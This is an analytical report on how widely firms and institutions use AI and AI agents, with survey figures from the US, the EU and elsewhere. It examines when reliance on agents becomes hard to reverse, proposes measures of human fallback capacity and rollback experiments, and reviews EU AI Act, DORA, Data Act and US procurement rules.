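The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 25.0% of firms had used AI in at least one business function in the two weeks to 1 November 2026. Most US firms are small, which keeps this figure low. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees were already using AI in May 2026, compared with 19.8% of firms nationally.

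*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in the more detailed supplement from the winter of 2025–26, 18% of all firms used AI, compared with 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services. In only 2.0% of answers, firms said AI had reduced their employment in the previous six months, and in 2.3% they said it had increased it. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that these figures were 2.6% and 2.8% two years earlier, when about 5% of firms used AI. Reported job cuts have therefore not risen with adoption. This is good evidence against mass dismissals so far, but weak evidence about fallbacks, because the question concerns total employment. A firm that moves its trained clerks to sales, or replaces a retiring examiner with a programmer, would report no change.

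In the European Union, the share of enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the official portal data.europa.eu. These figures cover enterprises with 10 or more employees, so they are not directly comparable with the American ones. In 2025, the share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat*.

Other measures are much higher. Allen (2026) found estimates between 18% and 78% in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, and attributes most of the spread to what each survey counts. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, so weighting a survey by employment gives large firms, the heaviest users, far more influence. In a third survey in the note, which asked workers themselves, 41% had used generative AI in their jobs, but only 12% had done so daily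 in the previous week. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) reports that 55.9% of businesses using Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. This measure may include businesses that hardly used the product, and it excludes those that rely on free tools.

Even when most firms use AI, their use may be shallow. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

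In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tried to measure integration depth directly by having a language model grade the annual reports of large US companies from 1 to 5. A 5 means that AI is embedded across the business and central to its strategy, and a 4 means that the company uses AI in production and expects a financial return. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Companies face legal penalties for false statements in these reports, so the grades are probably more reliable than press releases. But they measure how important AI is to a company, including as a product it sells, and technology companies account for two-thirds of those with deep integration. Meta's score of 5, for example, doesn't help a regulator judge whether a benefits office could manage without its agents.

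Hardly any of these figures isolate AI agents. The Census Bureau lists "virtual agents" among its examples of AI, beside voice recognition and machine learning, so a firm that transcribes its meetings counts the same as one whose agents settle insurance claims. The consulting firm McKinsey did ask about agents in mid-2025. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports that 62% of the organisations in McKinsey's survey were at least experimenting with agents and 23% were scaling them up. The gap suggests that most of the interest had not yet become regular use. In early 2026, ChatGPT's business customers were still using it almost entirely for ordinary chat, so a curve fitted to general AI use mostly describes chatbots.

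### A dip, and then a new question

In the summer of 2025, AI use seemed to be falling among large American firms. The Information reported that the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI had peaked at roughly 15% in June and fallen to around 11% by the end of August. Extending a logistic curve through those two points would have put the share at only about 2% a year later.

Part of the fall was probably chance. About 20,000 firms answered each round of the survey in late 2025, and Allen's breakdown implies that only about 440 of them had 250 or more employees. With samples of that size, two rounds can differ by more than four percentage points even if AI use has not changed. But an average over six rounds also fell, from about 14% to 12%, which is harder to explain by chance, so there may have been a real but smaller dip. Firms as a whole showed no such dip, and their use reached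 10% by October.

Nobody can tell from the survey whether large firms recovered from the dip, because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asks about "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and bookkeeping. The national figure rose from 10% to 17.3% between the two versions. Allen found that the increase varied by industry, from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing, so no single correction can join the two series.

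*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that AI use among large firms has risen steadily under the new question, from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October. It also reports that, to comply with an executive order, the Bureau began on 19 October to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The national figure was 24.6% before the change, 24.2% in the first round after it and 25.0% in the second, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

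The first change produced a sudden rise that would look just like an industry crossing a threshold. Growth under the old question would have taken about 15 months to produce the same rise. A forecaster who overlooked the change and connected the October 2025 and October 2026 figures would conclude that the takeover time was about four years, although the data from either question alone imply nearly nine.

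### Takeover times from two years to 34

Gupta and Kumar needed a growth rate k for AI agents in order to forecast which occupations they would affect. They compared three sources:

| Source | What it counts | k per year | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed, a job site, 2019 to 2026 | Job advertisements that mention AI | 0.13 | 34 years |
| McKinsey surveys, 2017 to 2025 | Organisations using AI of any kind | 0.25 | 18 years |
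| Gartner, a research firm, 2025 to 2026 | Business applications with an agent built in | About 2.1 | 2 years |

These are three different quantities. A hospital can use agents without advertising for AI specialists, and a software supplier can add an agent that the program's users never open. The slowest and fastest rates could both be accurate for what they measure, so the answer depends largely on which measure is chosen.

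The fits are also poor. The logistic curve explains 39% of the variation in job advertisements and 70% in the McKinsey surveys, which is low for quantities that mostly rise. The job curve has its midpoint in 2030, so with a ceiling of 100% it would have reached 38% by early 2026. The real figure was 4.8%. The ceiling must therefore be far lower, and the 34-year takeover time describes a slow climb to a small share. The Gartner rate is based on two points. Agents were in less than 5% of business applications in 2025, and Gartner forecasts 40% by the end of 2026. Gupta and Kumar calculated k from this eightfold increase, which gives the rate for exponential growth, not logistic growth. The logistic formula gives a k of about 2.5 and a takeover time of under two years.

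For the San Francisco area, they set k at 0.85, between the extremes, and then tested other values. They found that 2.5% of the 236 occupations they studied would pass their threshold for moderate risk there by 2027 with k at 0.40, and 87.3% would with k at 1.20. Their ranking of cities did not change, but a regulator could learn almost nothing from these results about when occupations would pass the threshold.

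Surveys that ask directly about use agree more closely. The rates below come from the first and last figures in each period, with a ceiling of 100%.

| Series | Change in share | k per year | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, old question, September 2023 to October 2025 | 3.7% to 10% | 0.51 | 9 years |
| US firms, broader question, November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 0.50 | 9 years |
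| US workers using generative AI, November 2024 to November 2025 | 31.0% to 40.7% | 0.42 | 10 years |
| EU enterprises, 2021 to 2023 | 7.7% to 8.1% | 0.03 | 160 years |
| EU enterprises, 2023 to 2025 | 8.1% to 20.0% | 0.52 | 8 years |

Except in the first European period, these rates are surprisingly close given how much the levels differ. A takeover time of eight to ten years is a reasonable estimate for AI in general if it eventually reaches every firm. But a European forecast fitted in 2023 would have been wrong by a factor of about 20, because ChatGPT was only just starting to affect the figures. Agents could change the pace of adoption similarly, and the surveys would show it only after it had begun.

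The ceiling is unknown too. If adoption levels off at 40% of US firms instead of 100%, the same figures since November 2025 give a k of 0.84 and a takeover time of about five years. Adoption would have passed its midpoint around March 2026, whereas with a 100% ceiling the midpoint is still two years away.

Forecasts over a few months are much more accurate. TechInformed describes a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' plans with their later use of AI. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. A regulator can therefore get a fairly good estimate of next year's adoption share. The record of past reversals is more useful than any adoption curve for judging what that share implies for rollback.

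### Does adoption share predict how hard it is to leave?

If it did, technologies with a higher peak share should have taken longer to remove.

| Case | Peak share | State of the fallback | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch voting machines | Municipalities with about 98% of voters | Intact | About a year |
| Hormone therapy in the US | 29.5% of postmenopausal women | None needed | 37% fewer prescriptions in about a year |
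| CFCs in industrial countries | Nearly all household refrigerators | None at first, until manufacturers developed substitutes | About 8 years |
| Phoenix, Canada | All 101 departments and agencies | Mostly dismantled before the launch | Unfinished after 10 years, with the last departments due to leave in about 2031 |
| Horizon, Britain | All post office branches | Gone before the Post Office wanted to leave | Unfinished after about 10 years |
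| Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks | Unknown, but no rival of similar ability was available there | Other suppliers' models | About 90% moved in just over six months |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Unknown | Intact after four months of use | Immediate, though some people evaded the block |

Voting machines, CFCs, Phoenix and Horizon were all close to universal, and leaving them took from one year to more than 15. A regulator who treated 90% adoption as the danger level would have issued the same warning about all four. For Phoenix, the warning would have come only after most of the fallback was gone.

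The state of the fallback separates the cases better. People left within about a year where it was intact or unnecessary, and are still trying to leave where it was gone. But this is partly hindsight, since it is easy to describe a fallback as intact once a rollback has succeeded. The table also has only seven cases, included because somebody documented them, and three of them involved replacing one product with another. The earlier comparison between Canadian departments with and without their own pay advisers is more convincing, because all the departments used Phoenix.

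An institution's adoption share is a poor guide to its own position, but the share across its whole sector may still matter, although these cases hardly test this. An institution that has lost its trained staff can recruit replacements only if other employers still train people, so the sector's share is a rough indicator of how much outside help will be available.

### Four things to measure instead

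The most useful single figure is coverage, the share of the current workload that trained staff could handle without AI. In the benefits office, it determines the longest wait after a sudden stop. Let c be coverage, with 1 meaning that staff could do everything. For the three months before recruits arrive, the backlog grows each month by 1 − c of a month's claims. The office then trains enough recruits to bring its capacity up to 1.2, and one clerk must teach for every four recruits. For those six months, the shortfall is

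1 − c + (1.2 − c)/4

and the longest wait, in months, is

3(1 − c) + 6[1 − c + (1.2 − c)/4] = 10.8 − 10.5c

This holds as long as the remaining clerks can teach all the recruits at once, which requires c to be at least 0.24. A six-month legal limit then requires coverage of about 46%. The office with 10,000 claims fell to that level when it had 46 clerks left, and the office that had kept all 100 clerks fell to it when claims grew to about 22,000 a month. The apparent thresholds in staff and volume are therefore a single threshold in coverage.

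Coverage depends on how fast trained staff work as well as how many remain, and people slow down. If 60 clerks now take twice as long over each claim as they used to, they cover 30% of the work. The office would then miss its limit even though its staffing records look safe.

A second measure, the time since somebody last did the work without AI, can warn of this decline. An office can easily calculate it from its records of who decided which claim. It should do so separately for each type of claim and each clerk, because a team may handle simple cases by hand every week and not have touched a disputed inheritance for two years. The pilots who could still fly but had forgotten how to navigate without the computer had this kind of gap. The measure does not show how well people would do the work.

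The rate at which people override the agents' decisions is harder to interpret. If agents make mistakes in 2% of claims and clerks catch 90% of those, clerks override 1.8% of decisions. If agents make mistakes in 6% and clerks catch only 30%, the rate is also 1.8%. The rate could therefore stay the same while the agents get worse and the clerks become less attentive. To check for this, the office can plant drafts with known errors among the real ones and count how many the clerks catch. It must remove the planted errors before they affect anyone.

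The fourth measure, a removal drill, gives the best evidence. In the benefits office, managers could reassign a random 5% of claims each month from the agents to clerks working without AI tools. That is 500 claims, or the work of five clerks at the old speed. If the clerks need twice as long, or if a colleague who rechecks the files finds more mistakes, managers will learn this before an emergency. Random selection matters because a manager who chooses the claims will tend to choose easy ones.

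Small drills don't show which other systems depend on the agents, because the agents are still running. To find those dependencies, one team has to switch the agents off completely for a few weeks. If the agents clear the backlog afterwards, the drill will be as misleading as a short outage.

National surveys could collect some of this. The U.S. Census Bureau already asks in its supplement whether firms have retrained staff or changed workflows because of AI. It could also ask firms what share of their work they could still do if their AI were unavailable for a month. Many managers would guess, and their guesses would probably be too high, so a statistics office would have to compare their answers with the results of drills at some of the same firms.

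### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Some systems show warning signs before they tip from one state to another. Ecologists who study lakes and climate scientists who study ice sheets look for "critical slowing down", in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point.

The model of human skill and delegation by Park and colleagues shows how this could apply to AI. Suppose the AI's capability K is below the tipping point of 1, and a busy month leads skilled staff to delegate a little more than usual. In the equations, delegation then returns to its normal level at a rate proportional to 1 − K. The return takes twice as long when K is 0.9 as when it is 0.8, and four times as long when K is 0.95, while at K = 1 delegation does not return to its normal level at all.

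Researchers usually can't observe a single recovery that clearly, so they look for signs of it in ordinary fluctuations. If half of every disturbance disappears within a month, the correlation between one month's figure and the next is 0.5. If only a tenth disappears, the correlation is 0.9, and the same shocks produce about four times as much variance. The usual warning that a threshold may be near is a rise in both correlation and variance.

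The method works only on a system that stays near a resting point while conditions change slowly. The national adoption share does not qualify because it is rising, and each month's figure resembles the last mainly because of that trend. A better candidate would be a measure that should stay level, such as the time clerks take to process a claim in their monthly drills.

Even then, an office would need about ten years of monthly figures before the change and another ten after it to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7, and it would still miss the difference about half the time. With weekly figures, each period would still have to last six to seven years. The Census Bureau asked its broader question in only 24 rounds before changing the wording again, and most institutions will replace their agents several times in a decade.

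False alarms are likely too. Harder claims, a new model with different faults or a slow change in the law could all make performance more variable without bringing a tipping point closer. A financial bust could likewise make adoption more variable. *Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a mathematical model of supply, demand and investment that settles down when investment is moderate but goes through repeated booms and busts when it is too high. If spending on AI followed that pattern, AI use would swing widely even if every institution had kept a full fallback. The model is theoretical and does not forecast a bust, but it shows that large swings in adoption need not mean that a threshold for rollback is near.

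The same signal, slower recovery from a small dip in use, can also mean that institutions are close to abandoning the technology. That is the opposite of what a regulator fears, and would be good news for anyone who wanted to leave. In the threshold equation, where a technology's advantage rises from a with no other users to a + r with everyone using it, full adoption recovers from a small dip at a rate of a + r. With r = 0.5 and a = −0.3, half of the dip is gone in 3.5 years. With a = −0.45, that takes 14 years.

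Some thresholds have no such warning signs. The benefits office's threshold of 46% coverage comes from a legal limit, and the office's own behaviour does not change at that point. Canada's pay advisers left mainly because of notices that took effect on a fixed date, which no statistical pattern in earlier pay data would have revealed.

Creating a small disturbance is more practical for an institution than waiting for one. If clerks need four days to regain their normal speed in the first yearly drill, six in the second and eleven in the third, managers have a reason to investigate. Three yearly drills take far less than 20 years, but they can't prove that a tipping point is near.

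### An experiment with staggered removals

A large benefits agency could test for a threshold while introducing agents. Suppose it has 100 similar offices. For comparison, it keeps agents out of ten of them and lets another ten use agents throughout. It sorts the other 80 into ten sets of eight, matching offices by caseload, type of claim and staff experience. Within each set, it randomly assigns two offices to stop using agents after 3 months, two after 6, two after 12 and two after 24. Each office then works without agents for at least six months.

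The lottery also decides which of the two offices with the same date maintains its fallback. The first replaces every clerk who leaves and has all clerks decide some claims by hand, while the second does neither. If long use alone made removal hard, both would struggle after 24 months, but if the difficulty came from losing the fallback, only the second would. All the offices use agents for nearly every claim, so adoption share cannot explain any difference between them.

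Before each removal, the agency measures coverage with a drill. Afterwards, it records how many claims each office decides, how many it decides wrongly, how long claimants wait, and the full reversal cost. The people who recheck decisions should not know which office made them. The main result is the number of weeks an office needs to match the output and accuracy of the ten that never had agents. Comparing against those ten also adjusts for changes in the claims over the two years.

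These invented figures, in weeks to recover, show what three different results might look like in the offices that let their fallback decline:

| Months of use before removal | No lasting effect | Gradual loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 1 | 16 | No recovery within six months |

The last column would be strong evidence that something changes between 12 and 24 months, but not of a sharp threshold, because a curve that steepens quickly could give the same four results. To distinguish the two, the agency would have to run a second round with many offices between 12 and 24 months, and plot recovery against both coverage and months of use. As a baseline, the formula for the benefits office predicts that each ten-point loss of coverage adds about one month to the longest wait, and that the wait rises faster below 24% coverage, when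 too few clerks remain to teach all the recruits at once. A jump at a higher level of coverage would suggest a mechanism that the formula leaves out.

With ten offices in each group, the test would detect only large effects. If recovery times typically vary by three weeks between similar offices, two groups would have to differ by about four weeks for the agency to have a good chance of noticing. The test could find a threshold like the one in the table, but could not locate it precisely.

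Slow recovery alone does not establish hysteresis. To test for it, the agency needs some offices whose managers can choose whether to use agents. It could charge each office's budget for every claim that agents decide, starting high and lowering the charge until the office adopts agents. Later, it could raise the charge until the office goes back to clerks. If both switches happen at the same charge, there is no hysteresis. If an office adopts agents at €6 a claim but goes back to clerks only at €10, the €4 gap is the extra charge needed to reverse the decision. Some managers may keep the agents because they like them, and others because they no longer have enough clerks. The offices with compulsory removals help to separate these two reasons, since they show whether similar offices can cope without agents.

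Claimants should not have to wait months longer because of the research. The agency would need a rule for restoring agents to any office whose waits approach the legal limit, and would then have to count that office as one that failed to recover. Staff may also behave differently if they know when the agents will return. The agency could reduce this problem by not announcing how long each removal will last. The results would apply only to one kind of work and the agents in use at the time, so a hospital or bank would need its own test.

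This experiment could find a threshold inside an office but not one that depends on how many other offices use agents. To find that kind, an authority would have to remove agents from a large part of a region at once and see whether the remaining offices also stop using them. In the threshold equation with a = −0.3 and r = 0.5, removing agents from half of the offices is enough to start a general decline, but adoption then falls by only about 1.25 percentage points in the first year. In a region with 200 offices, that is two or three offices, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary turnover.

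Comparing countries is an easier but weaker test. At the recent European growth rate, Romania would take about five years to reach Denmark's current level of AI adoption. If there is a threshold between their current national adoption shares, Danish firms should already find it harder to drop AI than similar Romanian firms do. The two economies differ in many other ways, so researchers would need to compare firms in the same industry and record how many trained staff each had kept.

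## When should safety standards be set if the threshold is uncertain?

Regulators can set some safety standards before anyone knows where the threshold lies. A rule that makes institutions keep a fallback is useful whatever fault later appears, so regulators can set it early. A detailed rule about how agents must be built is more likely to be wrong if set early, and may be hard to change. The European Union has postponed most of its design rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 or later. Exit rules already apply, but they mainly help institutions change suppliers. Few require institutions to keep people who could do the agents' work.

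### Most influence, least knowledge

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, regulators can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the benefits office, a regulator could protect the fallback in the first month by telling the office to keep replacing clerks who leave. Five years later, the regulator might know exactly what is wrong with the agents but have nobody to take over their work.

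The economist Paul David, who had used QWERTY to illustrate lock-in, reached a similar conclusion about technical standards in 1987. When a technology gains value with each new user, a small push can decide which version wins, but only while few users have committed to a version. David called this period a "narrow policy window" and compared the government to a blind giant, because it has the most influence when it knows the least. The window also closes without warning, because in Arthur's model lock-in can happen much sooner than usual if early adopters happen to choose the same version.

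Both accounts are about choosing well among technologies, which takes much more foresight than keeping a fallback. Even without knowing whether the agents will turn out to be biased, insecure or too expensive, a regulator can see that an office might one day have to stop using them. Collingridge, who did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, similarly recommended moving in small steps, choosing flexible designs and keeping mistakes easy to correct.

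The dilemma is also not absolute. Governments removed CFCs and Dutch voting machines long after both were established, although this took a treaty for CFCs and a surviving paper system for the voting machines. Herrera (2026) argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that governments should correct problems with AI before they become embedded in infrastructure and routines. The argument is conceptual and gives no way to estimate how much time is left.

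### What a way back is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 how to value keeping a choice open. Their example was the development of wild land, which people can postpone but not undo. If better information may arrive later, a decision that people can postpone or reverse is worth more than its average outcome. Economists call the difference option value.

Suppose wide use of AI agents yields a benefit of 10 in the first year and 40 in later years. There is a 20% chance that the agents prove harmful, in which case the later benefit disappears and the harm amounts to 5 if institutions can remove the agents and 100 if they cannot. A year of wide use is enough to reveal the harm.

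| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, reversible | 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 5 | 41 |
| Adopt now, irreversible | 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 | 22 |
| Wait a year, and the year reveals any harm | 0.8 × 40 | 32 |
| Wait a year, but only use reveals harm (irreversible) | 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 | 12 |

If adoption is reversible, waiting a year only loses the first year's benefit. If it is irreversible, the best decision depends on how institutions learn about the harm. Waiting is better if the year reveals the harm, and worse if it reveals nothing, because institutions then take the same risk a year later. Between these extremes, waiting is better if the year has more than an even chance of revealing the harm.

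The table also shows how much a society should be willing to pay for a fallback. Making adoption reversible raises its value from 22 to 41, so a fallback is worth up to 19 if the alternative is adopting without one. If waiting would reveal the harm, waiting is worth 32, and a fallback is worth paying for only if it costs less than 9. The payment resembles an insurance premium, since four times out of five the agents turn out to be harmless and nobody needs the fallback.

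These values are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 20% chance of harm. If that chance were below 10%, adopting at once would be better than waiting a year, even if the decision could not be reversed. The benefits office has too little reason to pay for the option, because claimants would suffer most of the harm from a failed rollback.

### Does knowledge come from time or from use?

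Economists have built two models of this problem that recommend different speeds of adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be slow. In their model, a new technology can spread to every sector of the economy, and it may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Society learns whether a disaster is coming only by waiting. If μ is the probability that there will ever be one, and λ the rate at which it would arrive, then each quiet year lowers μ according to

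dμ/dt = −λ μ (1 − μ)

This is the logistic equation with a minus sign. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. If it happens, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times their output. After ten years without a disaster, μ has fallen only to 13%, and after 20 years to 8%. Full adoption therefore takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

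If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay loses little when the benefits keep growing for a very long time. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Their remedies include a tax on use that varies by sector, and a "regulatory sandbox" in which less dangerous sectors adopt freely while the most dangerous ones wait until a set date.

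The 40-year figure comes from an example and is not a forecast. The example assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which is itself a reason to wait. The result also depends heavily on how fast society learns. If a disaster would happen after two years on average instead of 20, the formula gives full adoption after about 12 years.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies directly to this model and changes one assumption. Harm shows itself only if people use the technology, and the chance of seeing it in the first of two periods equals the share x that has adopted. If no harm appears, the probability of harm falls from μ to

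μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

A quiet period lowers the probability from 20% to 11% if half of institutions use AI, but only to 18% if a tenth do. Wide use now provides information, which is a reason to adopt sooner. The following table shows how learning changes first-period adoption in Gans's model, compared with no learning. An optimist is someone who would adopt even without learning.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
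|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt a little in order to learn |
| Time or laboratory tests reveal harm | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists do not change |

Suppose the yearly harm would be four times the yearly benefit and both periods count equally. Without learning, adoption makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If only use reveals the harm and adoption is reversible, the limit rises to 40%. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption makes sense only below 14%, and partial adoption up to about 29%. (These figures follow from the model's payoffs. Two of the formulas in the 2024 draft contain slips in the algebra, which do not affect its conclusions.)

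The two models differ less than their recommendations suggest. In both, irreversibility makes an optimist more cautious. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may help people learn, and say they separated learning from adoption mostly for simplicity. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as medicines, but less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour.

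The remaining disagreement is about how much a small trial can reveal. In the irreversible case from the earlier example, a trial might limit first-year adoption to a tenth of institutions, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm at stake. If the trial is certain to reveal any harm, it is worth 31, compared with 22 for adopting everywhere. If it has an even chance of revealing harm, the two options are worth the same. On Gans's assumption, a trial of this size has only a one-in-ten chance and is worth about 15, and the best choice would be to let three-quarters of institutions adopt at once.

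His assumption is probably too pessimistic about trials of AI agents. A single office that handles 10,000 claims a month would see a fault that affects one claim in a thousand about ten times a month. Some harms appear only at scale, such as every office trying to recruit from the same small pool of trained people. But the loss of a fallback takes time as well as use, and neither model includes this. Ten offices that use agents for two years can show what happens to clerks' skills over that period. A hundred offices would give a more precise answer, but no sooner. This harm is therefore a strong reason to start trials early, but a weak reason to adopt agents widely in order to learn.

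### Timetables in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most extensive attempt to set rules in advance. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Suppliers of these systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026.

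Less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

The standards matter because a supplier that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. The first standard came out in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026,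 on suppliers' quality management. The rest are still in development.

This is not unusually slow. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that European standards take six years on average and that the Commission wants to cut that to four. Six years from the request would be May 2029, nine months after the last high-risk duties apply.

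The next table shows the dates alongside projected AI use by European enterprises. The projections extend the growth between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, using two assumed limits on adoption. They cover all AI, not only agents, and are only as reliable as other logistic forecasts made this early.

| Date | What applies | Projected use, ceiling of 100% | Projected use, ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
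| August 2026 | High-risk duties, under the original law | 31% | 27% |
| December 2027 | Duties for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits | 47% | 34% |
| August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products | 56% | 36% |
| August 2030 | Duties for older systems used by public authorities | 78% | 39% |

Adoption share is a poor guide to whether an institution can stop using agents, and the effect on staff is a better one. Suppose the benefits office introduced its agents in August 2026 and stopped replacing clerks, who leave at 19% a year. The postponement to December 2027 lasts 16 months, during which the staff falls from 100 to about 76. Under the slower assumptions about hiring and training, the office needs 78 clerks to roll back within the legal limit on waiting times. By August 2030 it has 43, too few even under the faster assumptions.

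The 2030 date exists because the Act mostly exempts systems that are already in use. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties apply need not comply unless its design changes significantly, and the supplier may keep selling the same model. Such systems must still comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, but those for private employers have no deadline. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system sold before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Other critics told Soares that the exemption would encourage companies to rush their riskiest products to market.

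The exemption may matter less for agents than for other software, because suppliers update agents often and a new underlying model could count as a significant change. But the exemption also gives suppliers and their customers a reason not to update. If an employer replaces an exempt system with a safer one, the new system must comply, so the law makes changing vendors more expensive.

The postponement also has critics who consider the high-risk duties excessive. Raposo (2026), one of them, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has therefore only gained time.

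Even when the duties apply, they will do little to make rollback possible. The Act requires that people be able to override or stop a high-risk system, and that an institution suspend its use if it appears dangerous. It does not require the institution to keep enough trained staff to do the work afterwards, so an office with only 10 clerks could still comply in full.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on the security of AI agents in January 2026 and announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative the following month. The work covers security, how to identify agents and control their access, and how agents from different suppliers can work together. NIST's standards are voluntary, so institutions have no deadline to comply. Common protocols would make it easier to replace one supplier's agents with another's. They could also make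 it easier to connect agents to other systems, which would make rollback harder.

### Rules that keep an exit open

Some rules protect an institution's ability to stop using AI agents without requiring anyone to predict the threshold. Three such rules already apply to many AI systems, although they were written mainly with suppliers in mind.

| Rule | In effect since | What it protects | Main cost |
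|---|---|---|---|
| Exit plans under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | January 2025 | Vendor replacement, and sometimes a return to older software | Writing and testing the plans |
| Switching rights under the EU Data Act | September 2025 | Vendor replacement | Suppliers' lost fees and the work of making data portable |
| US federal rules on buying AI | October 2025 | Vendor replacement | Higher prices or fewer bidders, if suppliers object to the terms |
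| Required practice without AI | No general rule | Rollback | Slower and sometimes worse work during practice |

DORA requires banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU to have a documented and tested plan for leaving any outside computer service that supports a critical function, without disrupting their business. The firm must identify alternatives and set out how it would move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house. A bank could satisfy this by running the same kind of AI on its own computers, so the rule does not guarantee that the bank could return the work to people. The rule might still lead a bank to keep its older fraud software running.

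The requirement to test is the most valuable part. Canada launched Phoenix with a contingency plan that nobody had tested. Changing systems is also dangerous in itself. When the British bank TSB moved to a new computer system in 2018, up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. These cases are good evidence that poorly tested changes fail, but they don't show that DORA's plans succeed, which would take evidence from a firm that had to use one.

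The Data Act lets customers of cloud services leave with two months' notice and take their data. The supplier normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching. The law probably covers most AI agents that suppliers run in the cloud.

There is some evidence that the switching rules have affected prices. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all stopped charging departing customers for data transfer in 2024, more than a year before the rules applied. But the UK's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed supplier each year, and it blamed technical barriers as well as charges. A right to export data does not make an agent's prompts and tests work with another model, and it does not help an office that has no clerks to read the data.

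In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to protect themselves against vendor lock-in when they buy AI. New contracts should cover matters such as who owns the data, whether the agency can move its data and models elsewhere, and how the supplier will pass on its knowledge. These terms cost least before the agency signs, when suppliers are still competing for the work, so negotiating them then is a practical use of David's narrow window.

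The rules exclude national security systems, so the Pentagon's removal of Claude does not test them. A companion memorandum requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that fails to meet minimum safeguards. Like the European rules, it does not require them to keep people who could take over.

**Practice without AI.** Of the four, only this one directly protects the ability to return to human work. A regulator could require the benefits office to keep 46 trained clerks and have each decide claims by hand one day a week. They would handle about 920 claims a month, or 9% of the total, and could spend the rest of their time checking the agents' decisions or helping claimants. Keeping 46 clerks costs 46% of the old payroll, so the office would lose nearly half of the saving that probably justified using the agents.

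Aviation shows that urging people to practise is not enough. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not say how often pilots did so. A useful rule would therefore require records and tests as well as practice.

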